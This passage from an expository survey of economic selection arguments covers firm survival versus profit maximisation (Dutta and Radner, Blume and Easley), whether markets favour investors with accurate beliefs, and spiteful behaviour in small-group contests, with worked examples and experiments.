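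A profit-maximising firm that can choose between lines of business behaves like a survival-maximiser when it is close to bankruptcy, and takes more risk only as its cash grows. When its cash reaches *b\**, it chooses the line with the highest mean earnings, whatever the variance.

Dutta and Radner prove that a profit-maximiser's expected time to bankruptcy is finite, but it can still be very long. By the formulas in their proof, a profit-maximiser with the figures above lasts about 120 years on average. If the variance is 16 instead of 4, it lasts about 13 years, even though it keeps a larger reserve. At an interest rate of 5% and a variance of 4, the average is over 500 years, which is longer than the market for most products lasts. The result therefore matters mainly for firms with volatile earnings or impatient owners.

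### Which firms find investors

If investors can demand a high enough return, they will finance only profit-maximisers, and the firms able to last for ever will never open. Suppose opening the firm in the table costs £3 million in fees and equipment, on top of its £2 million in cash. At 10% interest, a profit-maximiser's expected withdrawals are worth about £15 million today, or £3 per pound invested. The withdrawals of a firm that pays out £1 million a year are worth about £6.9 million, or £1.38 per pound. Both firms can raise the money if investors can get only £1.20 per pound elsewhere, but only the profit-maximiser can if they can get £3.

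In Dutta and Radner's model, competition for capital sets this return. If there are enough equally good projects to absorb all the available money, entrepreneurs have to offer the most that such projects can yield, and only profit-maximisers find investors. If the best projects are few, some of the money has to go into worse ones, and the market return falls to what those can pay. Entrepreneurs with better projects can then satisfy their investors and have something left over. The result thus needs productivity to vary among firms. (It also holds if firms have no start-up costs that they cannot recover, because even the best firm can then use only a little money at its highest rate of return.)

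An entrepreneur who has money left after paying investors can use it to make the firm last. In one of Dutta and Radner's examples, he follows the profit-maximiser's plan and pays the investors their share on schedule, but leaves his own share in the firm. He may then still have cash after a run of losses that would have ruined a profit-maximiser. If so, from then on he withdraws less than the firm earns on average. His investors get the market return, and the firm has some chance of lasting for ever.

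Copying restores Friedman's conclusion only if anyone can copy the best firm immediately and without limit. Investors then have no reason to finance anyone but a profit-maximiser. If rivals can adopt the best technology only after a delay, however short, firms still differ in what they can offer investors when they open.

Profit-maximisers also lose their majority when new firms keep opening. Suppose that every year ten profit-maximisers open along with ten firms that withdraw £1 million a year, all with the figures in the table. The number of profit-maximisers levels off at about 1,200, where closures match openings. About six in every ten of the other firms never close, so they outnumber the profit-maximisers within 190 years and their number keeps rising. With a variance of 16, this takes less than 60 years, though few industries stay the same for even that long.

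### Rescues and takeovers

Profit-maximisers are certain to fail only if investors let bankrupt firms close. But a profit-maximiser that runs out of cash has only been unlucky, and its prospects are as good as ever. In the example above, investors who put in another £2 million would again own a firm worth about £15 million, so they should refuse only if the legal fees, advisers and other costs of arranging the rescue exceed £13 million.

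Dutta and Radner accept that a firm can survive in this way, but point out that it would need an endless series of rescues. If each rescue costs more than the last, investors will eventually prefer to scrap the firm. This reply is weak because they give no strong reason for costs to keep rising. Their better reply is that investors often cannot tell bad luck from bad management, so they may gain by dismissing any manager whose losses reach a certain size. Profit-maximising managers would then eventually lose their jobs, even if their firms stayed open.

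The firms that last for ever are instead vulnerable to takeover, because their cash grows without limit while they pay out less than they earn. Suppose one has built up £50 million and still withdraws £1 million a year. At 10% interest, those payments are worth at most £10 million to its shareholders, so a buyer could offer them £20 million, take the cash and keep £30 million. Dutta and Radner grant that the threat of takeover may limit such hoarding, but they expect some to remain where takeovers are expensive. Shareholders may have to fight a costly battle for control, and the firm may lose skills and knowledge when its managers leave.

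### Counting firms or counting wealth

Friedman claimed that businesses that maximise returns acquire the resources to expand. Counting surviving firms is a poor test of this claim because it gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which agents meet at random and compete. Some agents maximise their expected profit from each meeting, and others maximise their chance of avoiding bankruptcy in it. The survival-maximisers always make up more than half of the population, and may make up nearly all of it, but the profit-maximisers hold at least half of the wealth and may hold nearly all of it.

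Most firms would therefore probably be survival-maximisers, but profit-maximisers would hold at least as much of the money. For predicting prices and output, which was the purpose of Friedman's argument, it is usually more useful to know how much money each type holds than how many firms of each type there are.

### When firms grow by reinvesting

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, measure a firm's success by its capital. Each firm in their main model has one owner, who cannot borrow or lend. In every period the owner spends part of the firm's revenue on consumption and the rest on inputs for the next period. Owners foresee prices correctly and nothing happens by chance, so no firm suddenly goes bankrupt. A firm disappears only when its share of total capital shrinks to zero.

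In Blume and Easley's model, selection favours profit-maximisers. If two owners are equally patient and use the same technology, but one maximises profit while the other repeatedly falls short by some minimum proportion, the second is driven out. Firms in this model can double their output by doubling their inputs, so saving remains useful in production at any size. Dutta and Radner, by contrast, assume that a firm's opportunities run out as it grows, so a profit-maximiser stops saving at *b\**.

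A firm that doesn't maximise profit can outlast one that does if its owner is patient enough. In Blume and Easley's worked examples, owners reinvest a fixed proportion of revenue, and more patient owners reinvest more. Suppose a profit-maximiser earns 10% on its inputs and its owner reinvests 90% of revenue. Its capital shrinks by 1% each period (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99). A rival that earns only 5% but reinvests 96% grows by 0.8% (1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008). If these returns persist, the rival's capital grows about sixfold relative to the profit-maximiser's in a hundred periods. A badly run firm can also survive if it is the only producer of something people want, because the price would rise without limit if the firm shrank towards nothing.

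Economists wanted the selection argument to justify predicting that markets reach a competitive equilibrium, in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Blume and Easley show that a market can fail to reach this equilibrium even when every firm maximises profit.

In one example, a firm produces mainly good *x* and another produces mainly good *y*, and consumers want the two in fairly fixed proportions. If the first firm has too much capital, it produces so much *x* that the price collapses. The firm makes a loss and can afford fewer inputs for the next period. *X* is then scarce, so its price rises sharply and the firm ends up with too much capital again. Suppose that 10% more *x* relative to *y* lowers its relative price by a quarter. The first firm would have about 54% of the capital in the competitive equilibrium, but under Blume and Easley's period-by-period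 equations, its share ends up alternating between about 36% and 79%. If prices are still more sensitive, the cycles become longer and eventually chaotic, while with less sensitive prices the swings die away and the market reaches the equilibrium.

In a second example with four firms, the first two specialise, and together they could make more of both goods from the same inputs than the other two can. But when prices are sensitive enough, both specialists disappear and only the inefficient firms remain. This is probably because large swings in returns reduce a firm's long-run growth, as they did for the insects in the previous section, and the inefficient firms steady their returns by producing a more even mix of the goods. A newcomer with the first specialist's better technology also fails, even if it starts with a third of the capital. If the two specialists merged, however, the combined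 firm could divide its capital properly and would drive the others out.

The owners in the model cannot move money out of a firm before it makes losses, as investors who foresaw these swings would. Blume and Easley therefore add a market for capital. If all investors forecast correctly, none of them finances a badly run firm, so there are no such firms for selection to remove. If investors disagree, those with wrong forecasts may keep badly run firms open by financing them until their own money runs out. The next section covers whether these investors do run out of money.

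### An experiment on hoarding

Selection can favour cautious firms only if some people run firms cautiously. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) turned Dutta and Radner's model into a computer game to test how people behave.

Before each period, the player set a threshold for the cash in their account. The account started with 40 points, which then moved up or down at random five times a second, slightly more often up than down. Any cash above the threshold was withdrawn for the player to keep, and these withdrawals were the player's only earnings. If the cash ran out, the account was bankrupt until the next period. The period ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account was lost. The risk of a sudden end served as the interest rate, since it made a withdrawal now worth more than a withdrawal later.

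The main experiment had two treatments, and a threshold of 7 points maximised profit in both. An account with that threshold usually lasted until the end of the period in the high-survival treatment, but did so only 15% of the time in the low-survival treatment. Players in the high-survival treatment moved decisively towards the profit-maximising threshold, while those in the low-survival treatment kept too much cash, even as they gained experience.

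Risk aversion, in the usual sense of disliking variable earnings, cannot explain this, as Oprea shows in the supplement to the article (2014). Cash kept in the account helps prevent bankruptcy but can still be lost, whereas points already withdrawn are safe. A player who cared only about certainty would set a threshold of zero, take the 40 points and go bankrupt at once. Oprea calculated that a moderately risk-averse player should choose a threshold of 4 in the low-survival treatment and 7 in the high-survival one. The players instead set higher thresholds where survival was less likely. The typical player in the low-survival treatment could have earned more on average, with less variation, by keeping less cash.

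Players still set their thresholds too high when they got more feedback. In a further treatment with different odds, the best threshold was about 11, and each player's choice applied to four separate accounts at once. After about 45 periods, the median player still chose a threshold of 23, compared with 24.5 in a group with one account each. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, a threshold that high lowers expected withdrawals from about 41 points per account to about 36.

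Oprea also tested whether players still hoarded under different odds and a more flexible procedure. He paired each of two profit-maximising thresholds, about 11 and 22, with each of two survival rates, about a third and 88%. Where survival was likely, the median thresholds settled near 11 and 22. Where it was unlikely, the two medians were similar to each other and well above 22. These players could adjust their thresholds during a period, so some may have hoarded to avoid sitting idle after a bankruptcy. Players in the main experiment did not have that motive, because they could do nothing until the next period whether or not they survived.

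Oprea concludes that people are biased towards survival, probably because they mistake it for a sign of good earnings. Nothing in the game selects among players, since a bankrupt player starts again with the same 40 points. The experiment adds to Dutta and Radner's argument by providing evidence that the variety of behaviour they assume exists, at least among volunteers playing for modest sums. But a player with a high threshold still pays out everything above it, so a firm run this way would also fail eventually, though it would take longer.

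### Which firms close

Data on real firms show which ones close, but rarely what their managers were trying to do. Researchers usually ask instead whether less productive firms close more often, and they have often had to measure productivity by revenue, because few sources record prices and quantities separately. But revenue depends on demand as well as efficiency. Suppose two bakeries each spend £50 a day. One bakes 100 loaves and sells them for £1 each, while the other bakes 80 and sells them for £1.25 because its customers like them better. Both take £100, so they look equally productive, although the first is more efficient and the second faces stronger demand.

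Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities. More efficient producers tended to charge less, so studies based on revenue had mixed the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and understated both. So a producer can stay open because it makes things cheaply or because buyers will pay more for its product.

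This supports Alchian's modest claim that firms survive by making profits, however those profits come about. It is weaker evidence for Friedman's claim, since a firm can be efficient and popular without maximising anything. It also leaves Dutta and Radner's prediction open, because two equally efficient firms with equally loyal customers may still pay out very different shares of their earnings. Their model predicts that the one that keeps less cash will tend to close first. Profit may also depend on what a firm does to its rivals, and a later section covers Mark Schaffer's argument that a firm can outlast its rivals by harming them at its own expense.

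## Do investors with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth?

When investors can trade every risk and are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs eventually take nearly all the wealth from those with wrong ones. This result holds in models where total output stays within fixed limits and investors maximise standard expected utility. It can fail if investors cannot trade some risks, if those with wrong beliefs save more, or if investors have different attitudes to risk and delay. Even when the result holds, selection may take centuries.

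### Wealth shares as a population

Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who consistently forecast better than average would accumulate wealth. Their forecasts would then have more influence on prices, and prices would move closer to true values. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, name him as an early proponent of this argument. Selection here happens as trading moves wealth between investors, not through reproduction, and an investor's share of total wealth corresponds to a type's share of a population.

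Suppose Clara and Dan have £100 each and bet on a fair coin. Clara correctly believes that heads has a probability of 0.5, while Dan believes it is 0.6. A market sells 200 claims that pay £1 each if the coin lands heads and 200 that pay £1 each if it lands tails. Each spends all their money on claims, split according to their beliefs, so Clara spends £50 on heads and Dan spends £60. A heads claim therefore costs 55p, the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth, and a tails claim costs 45p.

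If the coin lands heads, Clara has £91 and Dan has £109. If it lands tails, Clara has £111 and Dan has £89. Dan's wealth relative to Clara's is multiplied by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, so he falls behind by about 2% per toss on average. As Clara's share of the wealth grows, the price of a heads claim approaches 50p.

These shares change by the same rule as the shares of strategies in separate generations. The economist Norman shows that, under certain conditions, investors' shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, which formally links the two theories. Investors also share the same risk because one toss decides everyone's bets, so the long-run growth rate determines who takes over.

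Clara and Dan are both rational optimisers, even though Dan's beliefs are wrong. Blume and Easley point out that expected utility theory does not restrict an investor's forecasts. Selection between Clara and Dan therefore favours accurate beliefs rather than consistency.

### The Kelly rule

Clara and Dan both follow a rule that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956 for gamblers who bet repeatedly and want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. Suppose an investor believes heads has probability *q*, spends a fraction *a* of their wealth on heads at price *p*, and spends the rest on tails at price 1 − *p*. Their wealth is multiplied by *a*/*p* or by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*), so the growth rate they expect is

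*q* ln(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is highest when *a* = *q*, whatever the price. A Kelly investor therefore "bets their beliefs", just as the best type of insect in the earlier example bet on wet weather with probability 0.7, the true probability of wet weather. The rule also maximises expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

In 1992 Blume and Easley proved that if all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, the one whose wealth has the highest expected logarithmic growth eventually owns all the wealth. A Kelly investor with correct beliefs has the highest expected logarithmic growth, but other rational investors with correct beliefs may not.

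To see why, suppose the coin decides whether the harvest is good (four tonnes) or poor (one tonne), and investors buy claims to a share of each possible harvest. Eve knows the odds but is more cautious than a Kelly investor; her utility is −1 divided by her wealth. If Kelly investors with correct beliefs hold most of the wealth, she spends a third of her money on claims to the good harvest and two thirds on claims to the poor one. Clara spends half on each. Eve's wealth relative to Clara's is multiplied by 2/3 after a good harvest and 4/3 after a poor one, so in the long run she falls behind by nearly 6% a year.

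Dan, who thinks good harvests have a probability of 0.6, falls behind Clara by only 2%. If he and Eve were the only investors and saved equally, he would end up with almost all the wealth, even though only her beliefs are accurate.

### When investors choose how much to save

The assumption of equal saving matters because a cautious investor like Eve might choose to save more. Sandroni (*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, 2000) and Blume and Easley (*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, 2006) studied investors who choose how much to save. For their main results, they assumed complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Eve then saves enough to make up for her slower growth, so survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

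The result follows from how people trade. Let β be an investor's discount factor, the weight they give to utility next period relative to this one. Let *P* be the probability they gave at the outset to the sequence of events that actually occurred. Investors trade claims until nobody can gain from a further exchange, and at that point

(Dan's marginal utility)/(Clara's marginal utility) = *k* × (β_Clara/β_Dan)ᵗ × (*P*_Clara/*P*_Dan),

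where *k* is a constant and marginal utility is the value of a little more consumption. If the right-hand side grows without limit, Dan's consumption must shrink to nothing, because extra consumption becomes that valuable only to someone who has almost none. For example, if 100 tosses produce 50 heads, Clara gave that sequence 7.7 times the probability Dan did. He thought it unlikely, so he sold her his claims to consumption in that case.

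The average rate at which wrong beliefs fall behind in this way is their relative entropy. If outcome *s* has true probability *q*ₛ and an investor believes it is *b*ₛ, their relative entropy is

*I* = Σ *q*ₛ ln(*q*ₛ/*b*ₛ).

The relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to an investor's beliefs is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Dan's is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020 per toss. If he and Clara are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, her wealth relative to his grows tenfold in about 113 tosses (ln 10/0.0204).

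Blume and Easley combine the two influences in a survival index, ln β − *I*. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. Dan can therefore outlast Clara if his discount factor is at least about 2% higher than hers, for example 0.97 against 0.95. The price of a heads claim would then converge to 60p, although the coin is fair.

Selection also cannot make prices more accurate than the beliefs of the investors who remain. Suppose a coin is fair, but one investor thinks the probability of heads is 0.39 and another thinks it is 0.6. While they are equally rich, their errors nearly cancel, and a claim that pays £1 on heads costs 49.5p. But the second investor is slightly closer to the truth, so he ends up with the wealth and the price rises to 60p. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about earlier models, in which selecting the most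 accurate investor removes the benefit of balancing opposite errors. If the two beliefs are 0.4 and 0.6, the errors are equally large, so each investor holds almost all the wealth at times but neither keeps it, and the price keeps swinging between 40p and 60p.

Blume and Easley also report Scott Condie's work on investors who violate expected utility theory. These investors consider several sets of odds and judge each portfolio by the set that is worst for it. When total output varies, as with the harvests, they do not survive against expected utility maximisers with correct beliefs. When total output is constant, they can survive by refusing to bet. In either case, they have no long-run effect on prices.

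### Learning the odds

Investors rarely know the odds at the start. Suppose Fred treats every probability of heads as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule after each toss. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, his wealth relative to Clara's has fallen by a factor of about eight, roughly the same as Dan's. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, Fred's has fallen by a factor of 80 and Dan's by a factor of more than 10⁸⁸. Fred's forecasts converge on the truth, but his wealth share still tends to zero. Blume and Easley found that investors with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly and lose wealth share to those with fewer.

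*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian investors with "no-regret" learners, a kind of algorithm from computer science. Regret is how far the logarithm of an investor's wealth falls short of what it would have been under the best fixed division of money, chosen in hindsight. No-regret algorithms, including Fred's rule, keep average regret close to zero over time, however events arise.

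Easley and colleagues proved that an investor survives only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount. Fred's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. Suppose he competes with a Bayesian who chooses among a short list of possible odds. If the true odds are on the list, the Bayesian's expected regret is bounded, so Fred vanishes. If they aren't, the Bayesian vanishes instead, however close the nearest listed odds are to the true ones.

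A small error takes a long time to matter. If the closest figure on the Bayesian's list is 0.49, he loses only 0.0002 per toss, and Fred typically needs about 24,000 tosses to overtake him. Small random mistakes in updating can also ruin a Bayesian, as can a change in the odds. Suppose a Bayesian considers only 0.4 and 0.6, and has watched 1,000 tosses of a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.6. If the probability then changes to 0.4, he needs about 1,000 more tosses before he thinks 0.4 is as likely as 0.6. Easley and colleagues suggest never letting the weight on any possibility become too small, so that the investor can return to it quickly.

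### Risks that nobody can trade

An investor with accurate beliefs profits by betting against investors with mistaken ones. In incomplete markets, that bet may not be available, and a mistaken belief may even help the investor who holds it.

Blume and Easley give an example in which two investors can buy only one asset. The asset always doubles their money, but one investor, the optimist, always expects it to triple. Under the preferences assumed in the example, the accurate investor saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate investor's grows by half each period. If they start equal, the accurate investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. If they could also trade a claim that paid only when the asset tripled, the optimist would keep buying it from the accurate investor, and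 the optimist's share of their wealth would eventually shrink towards zero.

Not every accurate investor is vulnerable in this way. Blume and Easley cite Sandroni's observation that markets favour investors with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs even when markets are incomplete. Investors with logarithmic utility save the same fraction of their wealth whatever return they expect, so optimism does not lead them to save more.

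Acquiring accurate beliefs can also cost money. Blume and Easley cite a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders must pay for their information and uninformed traders survive.

### Overconfident traders

Economists call people who trade on worthless information or false beliefs "noise traders". In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) found that noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary can earn higher expected returns than rational investors, as long as their trading does not affect prices.

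Overconfidence can help an investor who would otherwise be too cautious for their wealth to grow quickly. Suppose shares return an average of five percentage points a year more than a savings account, with a standard deviation of 20%. The investors in the table are all three times as risk-averse as a Kelly investor, but they disagree about the variance of share returns.

| Believed variance | Share of wealth in shares | Long-run growth above the savings rate |
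|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42% | 1.7 points a year |
| Half the true figure | 83% | 2.8 points a year |
| A sixth of the true figure | 250%, mostly borrowed | None |

A Kelly investor with correct beliefs would hold 125% in shares and do better than any of them, at 3.1 points a year. Moderate overconfidence wins here only because the accurate investor deliberately accepts slower growth in return for safety.

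De Long and colleagues concluded that noise traders can come to dominate a market, despite taking excessive risk and consuming more. Blume and Easley object that prices in that model do not respond to what the noise traders do. If these traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational investors could exploit those mistakes.

Blume and Easley also reject the claim that noise traders can thrive as a group while each one's share of wealth dwindles. Suppose each trader bets on their own coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, and a correct bet doubles the stake. Accurate traders put 60% of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails, while overconfident ones put 90% on heads and the rest on tails. An overconfident trader's wealth grows by 16% per toss on average, compared with 4% for an accurate one. But the overconfident average is high only because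 a few traders get unusually many heads, and a typical overconfident trader loses a quarter of their wealth per toss in the long run.

With a million traders of each kind, the overconfident group is about three times as rich as the other group after ten tosses. It typically falls behind within 200 tosses, because even the luckiest of a million people cannot stay lucky enough for that long. Only an infinite group would always contain someone lucky enough. Kuhle's mixers had to be infinite in number for the same reason.

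### Growth, risk and timing

An investor's utility function matters again if the economy keeps growing. Suppose output is certain to rise by 3% a period. An accurate investor with Eve's utility function expects to be richer later, so she values extra future consumption less and saves less. In Blume and Easley's formula, this lowers her survival index as much as a 3% cut in her discount factor would. Dan's error lowers his index only as much as a 2% cut would, so he outlasts her if he has logarithmic utility and the same discount factor.

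Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, likewise found that survival depends on accuracy, patience and risk aversion together. Investors with wrong beliefs eventually vanish if everyone has the same preferences, but when preferences differ even slightly, an investor who stays badly wrong can come to dominate.

In the usual theory, the curvature of an investor's utility function determines both how much they dislike gambles and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. These attitudes need not go together, so economists use "recursive preferences" to model them separately. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied two groups of investors with such preferences, one with less accurate beliefs than the other. When the investors dislike risk more than they dislike uneven consumption, the less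 accurate group can dominate, or both groups can survive, for a broad range of plausible parameter values.

Optimists can gain in two ways in such an economy. They hold more shares, so they collect more of the reward for bearing risk. They also expect high returns, which makes them save more if they are willing to postpone consumption. When there are few optimists, other investors set the prices, so shares look especially cheap to the optimists and they save even more. This helps a small group of optimists recover instead of vanishing.

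### How long selection takes

Clara needs 113 tosses to increase her wealth tenfold relative to Dan's. That takes less than six months if they bet every trading day, but more than a century if they bet once a year. When Yan set his model's parameters to realistic values, he found selection "excessively slow", even when investors had identical preferences.

Suppose annual returns on shares have a standard deviation of 16%, and an investor overestimates their average by two percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, the relative entropy is half the square of 2/16, or about 0.008 a year. An accurate investor with logarithmic utility would need nearly 300 years to increase their wealth tenfold relative to the mistaken investor's. The error is small compared with the usual yearly variation in returns, so it seldom determines who does better in any one year.

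Mistakes about many assets add up much faster. *Wealth share analysis with "fundamentalist/chartist" heterogeneous agents* (2014) describes work by Fedyk and colleagues in which investors with seemingly small errors suffer severe long-run losses when there are many assets. If an investor bet on 100 assets with independent returns and made the same two-point error about each, an accurate rival could gain tenfold in about three years.

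Investors also die, and new ones arrive with their own beliefs. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), this turnover is enough to make selection fail. Accurate investors die before their beliefs have made them rich, and prices are set by people who got rich by being right in the past.

### Evidence from traders

Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested market selection in a laboratory. They asked volunteers to divide their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the answer to a difficult reasoning problem. Because volunteers chose how much to consume, biased traders could survive by investing more than accurate ones.

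Most volunteers in the main treatment formed severely biased beliefs. Such errors are much harder to offset by saving than Dan's. A Kelly investor who thinks a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time has a relative entropy of 0.51 per toss. To keep up with an accurate investor, he would have to reinvest a share of his wealth about two thirds larger than the accurate investor's each time, which is impossible if the accurate investor already reinvests more than 60%.

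Prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if a particular event happens, offer evidence from outside the laboratory. As in the coin example, prices there depend on how much money backs each belief. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) therefore argues that differences between traders and voters distort an election price only if they affect the traders' forecasts and remain after weighting traders by the money they commit.

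In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, the largest prediction market. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. Successful traders tended to name a price and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept the prices on offer. Some of the winners' advantage may therefore come from how they trade rather than from better forecasts.

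Selection can favour accurate forecasters only if they keep forecasting well. Akey and colleagues found that traders' monthly performance persisted modestly, but warn that this may reflect which traders remain in the sample rather than skill. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026), another analysis of Polymarket, reports that past profits do not necessarily lead to a lasting advantage, or to profits for people who copy the winners.

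## Does survival depend on doing well or on doing better than rivals?

In a large population, one agent can hardly change the average payoff, so it can beat the average only by doing well itself. In a small group, it can also beat the average by lowering its rivals' payoffs. If agents survive by ranking above their rivals, selection can favour those that give up some of their own payoff to reduce their rivals' payoffs by more. The economist Mark Schaffer called such behaviour spiteful and worked out when it is stable. Schaffer (1989) used the idea against Milton Friedman in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, arguing that where firms have market power, meaning that each firm's output affects the price, a firm that sacrifices profit to harm its rivals may be more likely to survive than they are.

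### Stability in a small group

An ESS in a large population is always a Nash equilibrium, but the version for small populations in Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, need not be. Suppose everyone in a group competes with everyone else using strategy *s*, and one player then switches to *m*. The strategy *s* is a finite-population ESS if, for every alternative *m*,

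payoff of a player still using *s* ≥ payoff of the player using *m*,

with both payoffs measured after the switch. A Nash equilibrium instead compares the switcher's payoff before and after. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, point out that a finite-population ESS is a Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which players maximise the difference between their own payoff and their rivals'.

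Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, use a contest in which the two solutions differ. Each of four players has 100 points and decides how many to invest in competing for a prize of 100. They divide the prize in proportion to their investments and keep whatever they did not invest. Lobbying for a subsidy has a similar structure. If a player invests *x* and the four invest *T* in total, the player's payoff is

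100 − *x* + 100*x*/*T*.

In the Nash equilibrium, each player invests 18.75 and earns 106.25. If one player invests 25 instead, their payoff falls slightly, to 105.8, but each rival's falls further, to 104.3. If the lowest earner then has to leave, the player who invested 25 is safe.

If all four invest 25, each gets 100. A player who goes back to 18.75 does better, with 101.25, but comes last because the other three now get 101.67 each. The ESS is therefore 25, at which the players together spend as much on the contest as the prize is worth.

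Rewriting the payoff as 100 + *x*(100/*T* − 1) shows why 25 is safe. If the total investment is below 100, each point invested returns more than a point, so whoever invests least earns least. The average investment is then below 25, so someone must have invested less than a player who invests 25. If the total is above 100, each point returns less than a point, so whoever invests most earns least, and someone must have invested more than 25. A player who invests 25 can therefore share last place only if the total is exactly 100, when all four players tie. Duffy and colleagues prove that no other investment guarantees a payoff at least as high as the rivals' average.

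With *n* players and a prize of *V*, the Nash investment is (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² and the ESS investment is *V*/*n*, which is *V*/*n*² higher.

| Players | Nash investment | ESS investment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

Spite matters most in small groups because a single player's investment there takes a larger share of the prize from each rival.

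Selection can even favour a level of investment at which everyone loses. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, found that players following the ESS may together invest more than the prize is worth if large investments count more than proportionally. Suppose that doubling an investment multiplies a player's claim on the prize by 2.3. With four players, each following the ESS then invests 30 points for a share worth 25. A player who stopped investing would avoid the loss of 5 points but would come last, because each rival would then make a profit of 3.3 points.

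### An experiment with replacement

The players in Oprea's experiment on hoarding had no rivals. Duffy and colleagues had people compete with one another by running the four-player contest online with 336 students from two University of California campuses. Each of the 24 sessions began with four players, while ten more students waited to join. After every round there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would permanently replace one player. In half the sessions, the player with the lowest payoff in that round left, and in the other half the computer picked who left at random. Everyone knew which rule applied. A session ended when an eleventh replacement was due, and sessions lasted 96 rounds on average.

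Players earned money only in the last round before each replacement and in the final round of the session. A typical payoff of 100 points was worth $5. Investing 25 instead of 18.75 against three Nash players cost about half a point, or 2 cents, so a player who cared only about money had good reason to avoid being replaced. The experiment therefore does not show whether people value survival for its own sake.

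| | Lowest earner leaves | Random player leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Average investment, whole session | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Average investment after the third replacement | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Average payoff per round | 99.9 | 96.6 |
| Original players who lasted the whole session | 9 of 48 | 4 of 48 |

In theory, players who are replaced at random should invest 18.75, and players who must avoid last place to survive should invest 25. Selection pressure should therefore have raised investment, but it lowered it. The difference is statistically significant after the third replacement, but not over the whole session. The surprising result is that players who were replaced at random invested more than either predicted amount. Such overspending is common in contest experiments. In earlier ones, participants together spent about 16% more than the prize was worth.

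When the total is above 100, the biggest investor earns least, so removing the lowest earner removes the player who overspends most. If the students had started at 18.75, the same rule would have removed the smallest investor and raised investment. Selection in this contest therefore pushes the total towards 100 from either side.

Lower investment also explains the higher payoffs, since the prize is fixed and players keep what they do not invest. Duffy and colleagues connect this with the idea that selection makes competition more efficient, but it is more efficient only compared with players who overspend. Players under pressure still earned about 6 points less per round than they would have in the Nash equilibrium, and slightly less than the 100 points each would have kept if there had been no prize.

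Selection pressure also made lifespans less equal. A player's risk of leaving was about 33% at each of the first two replacements they faced and about 13% at later ones, compared with 25% under random replacement. Average earnings per person were nearly the same under both rules, at $15.62 and $15.29 before a fixed participation fee, because each session had the same number of payments. Under selection pressure, long-lived players collected more of those payments and newcomers collected fewer.

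### Did the players learn, or did the others leave?

Investment can fall because players change their behaviour under threat or because big investors lose their places. Duffy and colleagues stress adaptation, writing in their summary that many participants "adapt quickly to survive". Players who had survived a replacement under pressure did invest close to 25, whatever the others did. But this would also happen if nobody learned and the players who stayed had happened to start near 25.

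The players' early choices suggest that much of the difference arose in this way. Under pressure, players who later survived at least two replacements were on average 9 points away from 25 before their first replacement, while the others averaged 18.5. The long-lived players were already closer to 25 in their first two rounds, although they predicted their rivals' investments no better. They also moved about 1.3 points closer per round before their first replacement, while the short-lived players moved slightly away. This difference in learning was small and only just statistically significant.

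Duffy and colleagues then built a statistical model that predicted, from a player's early choices, whether they would last under pressure. Applied to the players under random replacement, the model gave almost the same spread of predicted survival chances. Newcomers thus seem to have started out much the same under both rules, and Duffy and colleagues conclude that selection changed behaviour mainly by determining who stayed. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which emphasises adaptation. The evidence for removal is stronger than the evidence for adaptation, but the model uses only choices made before a player's first replacement, so players may still have learned later.

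Players in the experiment had no offspring, and newcomers did not see how earlier players had invested. Good play therefore became more common only because people who played well stayed in longer.

### Copying the most successful firm

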